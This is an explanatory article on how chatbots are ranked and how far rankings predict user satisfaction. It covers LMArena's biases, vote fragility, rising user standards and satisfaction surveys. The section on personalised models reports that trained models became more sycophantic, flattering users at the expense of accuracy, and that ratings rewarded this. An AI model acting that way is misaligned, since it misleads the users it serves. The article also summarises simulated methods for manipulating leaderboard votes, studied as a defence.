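In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes users' confusion, since they didn't find the model better than those ranked below it. A likely reason is that the version Meta had entered was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one users could get. Arena said it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had many other developers.

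The votes may have accurately measured how much people liked the version they saw, but users couldn't get that version. More votes would only have made the wrong model's score more precise. Singh and colleagues found that nothing guaranteed that a model ranked on Arena matched the public one.

Arena's policy now requires developers who want a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. They must also make the model public within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the two versions differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

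### Access to prompts and votes

Arena's conversations can also help developers improve their models. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can usually request only 20% of the data involving it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

LMArena objected that the study put open models' share at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because they count different models as open. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers may not share the training data or code. Together they make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. By either total, OpenAI and Google together received about as much data as all the open models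 combined.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. The weights in the ranking formula are meant to keep this from biasing the scores, but they don't give the other developers more prompts to learn from.

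To estimate how useful Arena data might be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the improvement did not carry over to general knowledge.

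LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its model rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment does make some advantage on the live site plausible, especially because people repeat prompts. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A model that has learned what Arena visitors ask may also please them more, but the benefit may not extend to people who ask about other things.

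### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models in the audit had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones.

Votes for or against a model still count after it is retired, which can distort the ranking if visitors later ask different kinds of questions. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from this increase. Its old results would also affect the scores of the models it had faced.

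Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model before the main task changed, the final order of the four changed too. They gave the models very uneven strengths, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, so the simulation shows that the error is possible but not how large it is on Arena. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues restated all four of their main findings, on private testing, unequal access, training and retirement, when they presented the study at NeurIPS 2025.

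### How few votes can change first place

Even if every developer had the same opportunities, the ranking of the top models could depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

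| Dataset | Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |

In the text dataset, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 Turbo past another into first place. It had lost both, surprisingly, to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

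Huang and colleagues tested the worst case by removing the most damaging votes they could find. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. A similar weakness in the basketball data suggests that the cause is a close contest at the top, which can occur even when individual results are reliable. Confidence intervals normally reveal such near-ties, but Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model alone in first place under the interval rule lost that position after they removed a small share of votes.

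MT-bench was more robust. Its 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts judged the answers. It also compares only six models, so the gaps between them can be clearer.

Careless voting can move models further in the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones shifted two models by up to five places.

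### Deliberate manipulation

If a few votes can separate two models, someone may try to cast them dishonestly. Huang and colleagues also cite Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could change the top of Arena's ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated a wider range of methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models: dishonest votes, prompts chosen to suit one model, and extra models entered to shift the others' scores.

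Dishonest votes raised a model by up to 20 places, while chosen prompts and extra models each raised one by up to 15. Combining chosen prompts with extra models raised a model by 45 places in an extreme case, but only nine models gained more than 10 places this way. These results came from adding up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about a tenth of the dataset. Fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were enough to raise many models by two or three places.

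The number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same small rise might take up to 100,000 dishonest ones. Its leaderboards for code and search are closer in size to the dataset and therefore easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to change models' rankings on the live site, so they don't know how much Arena's filters would have caught. Their main results for dishonest voting also assume that the manipulator can recognise the anonymous models.

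Some of the instability would occur even if everyone acted honestly. When the researchers left out all the models from one family, the relative positions of the remaining models changed by up to four places. Because every model's score depends on other models' results, a model can rise or fall just because a new one is added.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest different defences against each method. Requiring voters to log in and verify their identity would make mass voting harder. Arena could also look for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and stop people viewing many comparisons without voting. Grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight would limit the effect of chosen prompts. Arena could counter extra models by refusing to accept many similar entries at once, or by changing the formula to give more weight to wins by strong models. The largest gain from extra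 models fell from 15 places to 8 under the changed formula, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Choosing the voters

Even an honest, well-protected leaderboard would reflect the preferences of the people who visit it. In October 2024 the French government opened a comparison site, compar:IA, for a mainly French-speaking public. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The site has no commercial income, and anyone can obtain its data, except for the roughly 5% of conversations that a filter removes to protect privacy. This avoids the unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues criticised on Arena.

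The French site reaches a different public, but its visitors are still self-selected. Termignon and colleagues say that visitors tend to be people already interested in AI, and schools and universities use the site heavily. The site doesn't ask for an account or personal details, so the researchers can't tell how age or occupation affects the votes, or weight the votes to match the population. Visitors may also avoid work questions because the site can publish their prompts. Termignon and colleagues add that people on comparison sites may write short prompts to test the models rather than to get real tasks done.

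A recruited panel solves some of these problems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census data. All three work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies, so they have an interest in showing that recruited panels are better than volunteers. They have published their data for others to check.

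Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. They had to complete at least three turns before judging. Half the conversations lasted six turns or more, compared with an average of 1.3 in the early Arena data. An automated monitor warned people who made little effort and removed those who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants. At the end, participants chose a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and then overall.

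Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It had also led Arena's scores in July 2025, so Arena's volunteers and the recruited panel agreed on the leader. The panel's ranking was much less certain further down, where many models were statistically indistinguishable.

Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences may be noise, since small errors can reorder closely matched models, but noise alone wouldn't easily explain why age mattered almost twice as much as politics. A site whose visitors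 are mostly young could therefore give older users a misleading ranking, however many votes it collected.

Rankings also depended on what participants were judging. Grok 3 came second for reasoning and completing the task, but eighth for communication style and how smoothly the conversation went. Participants called a tie in 10% of overall verdicts, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to compare models on safety, or that the models may be similarly safe.

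Although participants often chose an overall winner, an automated review of the transcripts suggests that many were choosing between two models that had both done the job. GPT-4.1 rated 92.6% of conversations as having achieved their purpose, though an automated judge could miss errors just as users do.

HUMAINE also has limits. Participants earned £9 an hour for talking to a chatbot, so they didn't necessarily need its help. The weighting didn't account for gender, education or income, and the study covered only two countries.

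### Personalised models

If groups differ in what they prefer, a model adapted to each user might please more people than any single model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in an earlier study, PRISM. Two years after that study, the participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had trained the second on the ratings of everyone in PRISM, and the third on the same ratings plus a representation of each person's preferences. The fourth had no such training but received a written description of the user. Participants used all four models in each of four conversations, including one about their emotional wellbeing.

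| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the user's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's ratings. Adding the user's own preferences raised the rating by only 1.5 points more, and the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. The model given a written description did worse, largely because its answers were shorter. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose it. The trained models' advantage also shrank, but the individually trained model remained ahead of the standard one.

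Training also made the models behave more like a friend, and an automated grader scored them higher for specific, tailored advice and for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Participants gave higher ratings when these traits were stronger, even after the researchers accounted for length. Each extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, compared with 4.9 for specificity. These are correlations from short conversations, so they don't show how people would feel about a flattering chatbot after months of use.

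Participants in the experiment rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and separately ranked the four models. The two methods identified the same favourite 69% of the time. Behaviour matched stated preference much less often. The model participants spoke to first, or wrote most to, was their stated favourite in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the humans, but it identified an individual's favourite only 32% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 40% when it read the participant's actual conversations, but people's own ratings and rankings agreed 69% of the time.

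## Whether higher-ranked chatbots have more satisfied users

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. This means that no particular score marks the point where users start to be satisfied.

Suppose 100 people compare two excellent chatbots, A and B. 49 prefer A, 21 prefer B and 30 vote for a tie because both answers are fine. Another 100 people compare two poor chatbots, C and D. 49 prefer C, 21 prefer D and 30 vote "both are bad". If a tie and a "both are bad" vote each count as half a win for both models, A and C each get 64 wins out of 100, a lead of 100 points. Everyone in the first group may have been happy with the answers. In the second group, even the 49 people who chose C may have thought it was useless, though less so than D.

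Votes across the two pairs, such as A against C, would put A and B above C and D, but they wouldn't show which of the four, if any, were good enough to use. If every chatbot improved by the same amount, users might be much happier while the scores stayed the same.

Rankings could still predict satisfaction in practice. If people are usually more satisfied with the answers they prefer, higher-ranked models should have more satisfied users at any given time. Arena's votes allow a partial check, because a "both are bad" vote comes close to an absolute rating.

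### Rejections on Arena

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, dividing them into thirds by the average score of the two models. Voters chose "both are bad" in 20.4% of comparisons in the weakest third, 16.3% in the middle third and 14.5% in the strongest. Higher-ranked models disappointed people less often, but the difference was modest.

The link between ranking and satisfaction disappeared over time. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

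To find out why, Chen and colleagues looked at how verdicts on the same pairs of models changed. To keep the models fixed, they included only dated versions that developers present as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and models whose weights anyone can download. They excluded names that can point to a new model without notice, such as chatgpt-4o-latest. Their regression gave each of the 2,231 remaining pairs its own baseline, so a weak pair entering the site or a strong one leaving it could not produce a trend.

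For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), which is large relative to the average share of 17.1%. The rise also appears without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of these votes rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by roughly 1.5 points a month.

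Chen and colleagues explain a rejection with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

If two answers seem worth 6 and 5 out of 10 to a voter who rejects anything below 4, the voter picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better. A higher standard can therefore increase rejections without changing which model people prefer.

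The votes from 2024 fit this description. Between January and August, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, and that share had no trend (the 95% interval for its total change was −1.9 to 1.9 points). The stronger model's share had fallen during the first months of the data, when Arena had few votes on a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable preferences begins in December 2023.

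### Whether the voters had changed

Voters might have rejected more answers because they asked harder questions, because developers changed how they ran the models, or because Arena redesigned its voting page. Chen and colleagues reran the analysis in ways meant to remove each influence.

| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" votes, in points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
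| All votes, adjusted for the prompt and the length of the conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| All votes, within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

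A language model labeled every prompt by the same criteria, including its complexity and whether it needed specialist knowledge, and the adjustment for prompts used these labels. Unmeasured changes in the prompts could still have contributed to the rise. To explain all of it, they would have to be 36 times as important as the measured changes under one common assumption, but only 2.7 times as important under a much stricter one.

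A developer can also change a fixed model's hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked the answer lengths of 40 models. Only eight models had stable answer lengths, and rejections rose among those too. The voting page changed 56 times during the period, but the share of rejections did not jump more at the major changes than at dates chosen for comparison.

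The direction of the change is more consistent across these checks than its size. In the strictest checks, the rise is about 1 point a month, which would still add up to about 12 points in a year.

The clearest sign that individual voters became harsher comes from those who returned. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month each. These voters were 6% of all voters but cast 29% of the votes, and they became harsher at about the same rate as the site as a whole. The smaller group who happened to judge the same pair again at least a month later also became harsher, although the estimate of 2.30 is much less precise.

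Newcomers also had higher standards. With each later month of arrival, a person's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection. Chen and colleagues explain this with adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a product against everything they have experienced in its category. By this explanation, later arrivals were already used to better chatbots, but they may also have been more critical to begin with. A single encounter with a strong model seems to matter little, since people were no harsher in their next vote.

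Chen and colleagues identified voters by a code derived from their network address. An office or a family could therefore count as one voter, and someone who used both a phone and a work computer could count as two. Some of the change "within the same voter" may have come from different people voting from the same address at different times. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether voters raised their threshold or looked more closely and noticed more flaws in answers of the same quality.

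They also don't establish that better chatbots caused the change. The average quality of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the change equally well. The data end in August 2024, and most of the votes date from that year. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and people's standards may have risen faster or slower than they did in this period.

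### Correcting for rising standards

Rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with the most data, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked rejections of its own unchanged model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they measured how much rejections had risen in pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the rise in its own pairs. For example, if rejections rose from 15% to 23% in one model's pairs and by 7 points in the reference pairs over the same months, the corrected rise would be 1 point. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant increase, and one had a significant decrease.

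The same method could work for thumbs-up rates or satisfaction surveys if companies asked people to rate a few old answers alongside new ones. Reusing exactly the same prompts and answers would give a more stable reference than reusing the same models, which still receive new questions. On a site such as Arena, however, visitors would have to keep seeing answers from outdated models.

The corrected figure helps a company judge whether its product has changed. But if users now need more from a chatbot than they did a year ago, the uncorrected figure better describes how satisfied they are, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

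### A survey of seven products

Arena's voters judge anonymous answers, while respondents to satisfaction surveys rate products they have chosen and used. In late 2025, Awan and colleagues asked people to rate whichever of seven products they had used in the previous six months. Their comparisons use a second wave of 237 responses, and far fewer people rated some of the products.

| Product | People rating it | Average satisfaction (1–5) | 95% interval |
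|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The sample is too small to establish that the top three have reached parity, which Awan and colleagues infer from the lack of statistically significant differences between them. Claude's average was 0.02 points above ChatGPT's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.33 to +0.37 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent. The true difference could therefore favour either product and be larger than the 0.27 points between ChatGPT and Gemini.

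The lack of a significant difference between two products does not show that they are equal. ChatGPT's average was 0.83 points higher than Llama's, which is a large gap on a five-point scale. But Awan and colleagues compared 21 pairs of products and set a strict standard for significance to avoid false positives, and this gap did not meet it.

A study would need about 430 ratings of each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points, even without that stricter standard. To show that two products are practically equal, researchers would first have to decide what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fall within that margin. For a margin of 0.1 points, that would take at least 850 ratings of each product.

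The makeup of the sample also limits what we can conclude from the averages. Almost 80% of respondents used a chatbot every day or nearly every day. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82.4% had used at least two and 52.9% at least three. People with several chatbots can use each one for the work it does best, which may raise all the ratings. People who had stopped using a product more than six months earlier did not rate it, so its most disappointed users may be missing.

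### Larger surveys

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported that Claude had the highest user satisfaction of the three. The figures come from the polling company YouGov's continuous BrandIndex survey and cover people in the UK between March and July 2026. YouGov counts only current and former users of a product and subtracts the share who are dissatisfied from the share who are satisfied (Sellers, 2026, *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*). Claude scored 56.2, Gemini 46.5 and ChatGPT 46.0.

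These are net scores, so Claude's 56.2 does not mean that 56.2% of its users were satisfied. A score of about 56 could come from 60% satisfied and 4% dissatisfied, or from 75% satisfied and 19% dissatisfied.

Including former users changes the ranking, an effect that a company surveying only its current customers would miss. DeepSeek had the highest score among current users, 77.2, compared with 74.5 for Claude and 66.6 for ChatGPT. Among former users, DeepSeek scored 14.7, Claude 21.8 and ChatGPT 2.9. DeepSeek's overall score was 35.1, which put it seventh. If the overall score is an average across both groups, only about a third of DeepSeek's users had stayed, compared with about two thirds for Claude and ChatGPT. If DeepSeek had also kept two thirds of its users, it would have scored about 56 and tied with Claude.

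Satisfaction also differs from popularity. For its *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), YouGov asked people which AI tools they would consider and then which of those they preferred. ChatGPT came first with 30.0% of AI users, while Claude was fifth with 4.3%. Low awareness limited Claude's share, since only 36.6% had heard of it, compared with 92.7% for ChatGPT. People who seek out a less familiar chatbot may also be unusually likely to enjoy it. Claude's high satisfaction score therefore doesn't imply that the average ChatGPT user would be happier after switching.

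Claude also led in the United States, but by less. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers, 2026) gives Claude's score from February to July 2026 as 59.3, ahead of Apple Intelligence at 57.7, ChatGPT at 53.5 and Gemini at 51.3. YouGov's smallest samples for this comparison had just over 530 people. At that size, a score near 59 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so Claude's lead over Apple Intelligence could easily be due to chance. Another American comparison by YouGov put Claude at 62.5, but had Gemini slightly ahead of ChatGPT, 56.0 to 55.0.

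Another American survey, the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), ranked a different chatbot first. It surveyed 2,711 adults and gave AI platforms an overall score of 73 out of 100, according to ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*. Constellation Research's *AI platform ACSI scores lag airlines, social media and mortgage brokers* (2026) lists Gemini first with 76, then Microsoft's Copilot with 74, and Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each. SlashGear's *Not ChatGPT, Not Claude* (2026) adds Grok and Perplexity, both with 71.

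| Product | Awan and colleagues, late 2025 (1–5) | YouGov, UK 2026 (net score) | YouGov, US 2026 (net score) | ACSI, US 2026 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 73 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 73 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 76 |
| Perplexity | – | 43.7 | 49.0 | 71 |
| Copilot | – | 37.2 | 39.0–49.0 | 74 |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 | 35.1 | 39.0–49.0 | – |
| Grok | 3.50 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 71 |

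The columns use different scales, so only the order within each one is comparable. Gemini leads one survey and trails ChatGPT in two others. Copilot is second in the ACSI survey but far down YouGov's British list. Grok is at or near the bottom in all four columns, so the evidence that it ranks low is stronger than the evidence that any product ranks first.

Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. YouGov includes former users, and its net score depends on how many people are satisfied or dissatisfied, not on how strongly they feel. According to SlashGear, the ACSI scores draw on ratings of several qualities, including trust, accuracy, the interface and how well the chatbot handles complex tasks. Even perfectly accurate Arena scores could therefore agree with one satisfaction survey and disagree with another.

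### The missing test

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether Arena scores predict satisfaction in ordinary use. Such a test would need satisfaction ratings for many models from people who knew which model they had used, or whose software recorded it. It would also need Arena scores for the same model versions at about the same time. Awan and colleagues suggest that future research compare changes in Arena scores with the satisfaction of the same group of users over time.

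The available figures allow only a crude comparison. In the July 2025 Arena scores, the best Gemini model was ahead of the best Grok, OpenAI and DeepSeek models, in that order, and no Claude model was in the top seven. A few months later, Awan and colleagues found almost the reverse order, with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek ahead of Gemini and Grok.

At most, the figures make a very close match between Arena rank and satisfaction less likely. They don't establish that high Arena scores go with low satisfaction, because the comparison covers five companies and most of the differences in satisfaction are within the margin of error. Companies also released new models between July and the survey, and a person rating ChatGPT may have used several models.

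*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences inside a code editor, where programmers doing their own work chose between two code suggestions from different models. The resulting ranking differed from existing ones, which the researchers attributed to a more realistic mix of tasks. Their experiment tests whether preferences carry over from a public website to daily work. But these choices still only compare the suggestions with each other, and a programmer may pick the better one and then rewrite most of it.

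### Why rank and satisfaction may differ

People who vote on Arena may use chatbots for different things than most users do. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming or AI, and the models' ranking changed from topic to topic. A chatbot that writes excellent code can therefore have a high overall score without being the best choice for someone who wants help with letters or recipes.

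Satisfaction also depends on the task. Awan and colleagues found no clear overall leader, but people rated Claude significantly higher than Gemini for technical and analytical work (4.00 versus 3.19). For creating content, Gemini scored 3.48 and Claude 3.14. An average across all tasks can hide differences that matter to a particular user.

Some prompts on Arena are tests rather than requests for help. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question asking how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons that began with a bare greeting, compared with 72.5% of all comparisons. Jung and colleagues regard many of these choices as arbitrary. Some voters may really have preferred one chatbot's tone, but that would be little evidence of whether either chatbot could help them.

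Different people can also want different things from the same task. Age groups in HUMAINE's recruited panel ranked some models quite differently. YouGov found that Claude was the favourite of 7.5% of British knowledge workers, such as software developers and teachers, but only 2.1% of frontline workers, such as drivers and shop assistants. These figures measure preference rather than satisfaction, but they suggest that a ranking based on one group may not suit another.

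People's earlier experience may matter even more. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 100 people who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while 39 who had used another chatbot first gave it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between the highest- and lowest-rated products. The second group may have judged ChatGPT against a chatbot they already liked, but they may also have had needs that ChatGPT served poorly. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that the order caused the gap.

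The product around the model also has an influence. ChatGPT users rated its interface as more important in their choice (4.06 out of 5 on average) than the quality of its answers (3.55), but Arena gives every model the same interface. When people described what frustrated them about chatbots, 27% of their responses concerned lost context, usage limits or slow replies. A model has little chance to lose context in a short Arena comparison, and the votes do not reflect subscription limits.

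Microsoft's Copilot gives a rough idea of how much a product can affect satisfaction apart from its underlying model. Sellers notes that the Microsoft 365 version runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which also power ChatGPT. Yet Copilot's net satisfaction score in Britain was almost 9 points below ChatGPT's. The interface may explain part of this gap, but many people use Copilot because their employer provides it, and they may use it for different work. But in the ACSI survey, Copilot scored one point higher than ChatGPT.

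Finally, the scores at the top of Arena are so close that even a strong link with satisfaction would be hard to see. At the start of 2026, the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of comparisons. If Arena scores and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across all models, it would fall to about 0.3 among leading models whose scores were only a quarter as spread out, assuming everything else that affects satisfaction varied just as much. A buyer could still learn a lot from the ranking when choosing between a leading model and one 300 points below it, but among the top few, price, speed and the work they need done could easily matter more.

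## What users' own messages reveal about satisfaction

Everyone who uses a chatbot writes to it, so analysts can use the implicit feedback in those messages to estimate how satisfied people are with their own conversations, including people who would not answer a survey. Arena also uses praise and corrections in its ranking of AI agents.

### From a follow-up message to a score

Suppose the tax user writes back that the box the chatbot named doesn't exist on her form. The chatbot names another box, and she replies, "Got it, thanks." The analyst, or more often a language model, labels each of her follow-up messages as praise, complaint, correction or neutral. On the assumption that people react to the answer they have just read, the complaint counts against the first answer and the thanks count in favour of the second. Her opening question gets no label because no answer came before it.

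Finally, the analyst combines the labels into a score for the conversation. If a complaint counts as −0.5 and praise as +0.5, a user who complains once and then gives praise once averages 0, the same as a user who expressed no opinion. Counting only the last message would give the first user +0.5.

*Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Google's Cider Chat, used the averaging rule. It covers about 6,300 conversations that 372 developers had with the assistant over nine weeks in 2025. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sorted their follow-up messages into five levels, from extremely negative (−1) to extremely positive (+1). Of all the developers' messages, about 7% were classified as negative, 1% as positive, and 75% as neutral, and the rest were opening messages. The method therefore found an opinion in about 8% of messages, while developers rated only 0.6% of turns.

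### What the method misses or misreads

A third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so they received no score. Some of these developers may have stopped because the first answer solved their problem, and others because it was useless. The study also included only people who had made more than ten requests during the nine weeks, which excluded anyone who tried the assistant twice, disliked it and quit without complaining.

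Pasted text causes a different scoring mistake. Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the language model frequently misclassified these as complaints. Whenever a message looked negative, the researchers therefore had a language model separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, then scored only the developer's words. But a new error message can be evidence that the last answer didn't work, and this correction discards that evidence if the developer pastes the message without comment.

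Politeness can also hide dissatisfaction. Someone who writes "Thanks, could you try that again?" may be as disappointed as someone who swears, and some people may thank the chatbot out of habit before checking its answer. The Google researchers acknowledge that personality and stress affect what people write. They add that a developer can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a subtly wrong one, as the user was with the wrong tax answer.

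### How well the scores match other evidence

Only 32 messages had both a clear sentiment and a thumbs rating for the preceding answer. The two measures agreed more often than they would by chance, and the reported test result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

Two of the researchers also read 50 messages from each of the three categories, along with the surrounding conversation. Their labels matched the automatic ones 75% of the time overall: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The errors on neutral messages could matter most because neutral messages are so common. If a quarter of the roughly 27,000 messages labelled neutral contained an opinion, the method missed about 6,700 opinions and labelled fewer than 3,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on a small sample.

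The researchers then tested whether sentiment was related to later use. They averaged each developer's scores over four weeks and checked whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so average sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

If 80% of developers returned, and being in the happier half had a correlation of 0.15 with returning, then 86% of the happier half would return, compared with 74% of the unhappier half. A company with thousands of users could use such a difference to notice that one group was having more trouble than another. But it couldn't reliably predict who would leave, because about three quarters of the unhappier half would return anyway. With 372 developers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25.

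The correlation also doesn't show that bad answers drove people away. A developer who switched projects might have complained more during the change and then stopped using the assistant because the new work didn't require it.

### Why long conversations are ambiguous

Negative conversations averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones. In the Alexa Prize, by contrast, socialbots with longer conversations had higher ratings. People who chat for fun may keep talking because they are enjoying themselves, whereas a developer may need more turns to fix a bug.

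The Google figures may also partly reflect how many chances users had to complain. About 8.4% of follow-up messages were negative. If every follow-up had the same chance of being negative, 23% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one negative message, compared with 55% of ten-turn conversations. Long conversations would therefore look worse even if the answers in them were just as good.

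Other evidence suggests that long conversations can go wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 coding conversations from Arena and from *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users increasingly corrected errors. In conversations of more than four turns, 27% of the chatbots' failures to follow instructions came in the final fifth of the conversation, compared with 16% in the first fifth. But satisfaction was also lower for fixing or reorganising code than for questions about programming. A long conversation may therefore indicate a hard task, a poor chatbot or an interested user.

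### Complaints and follow-up questions

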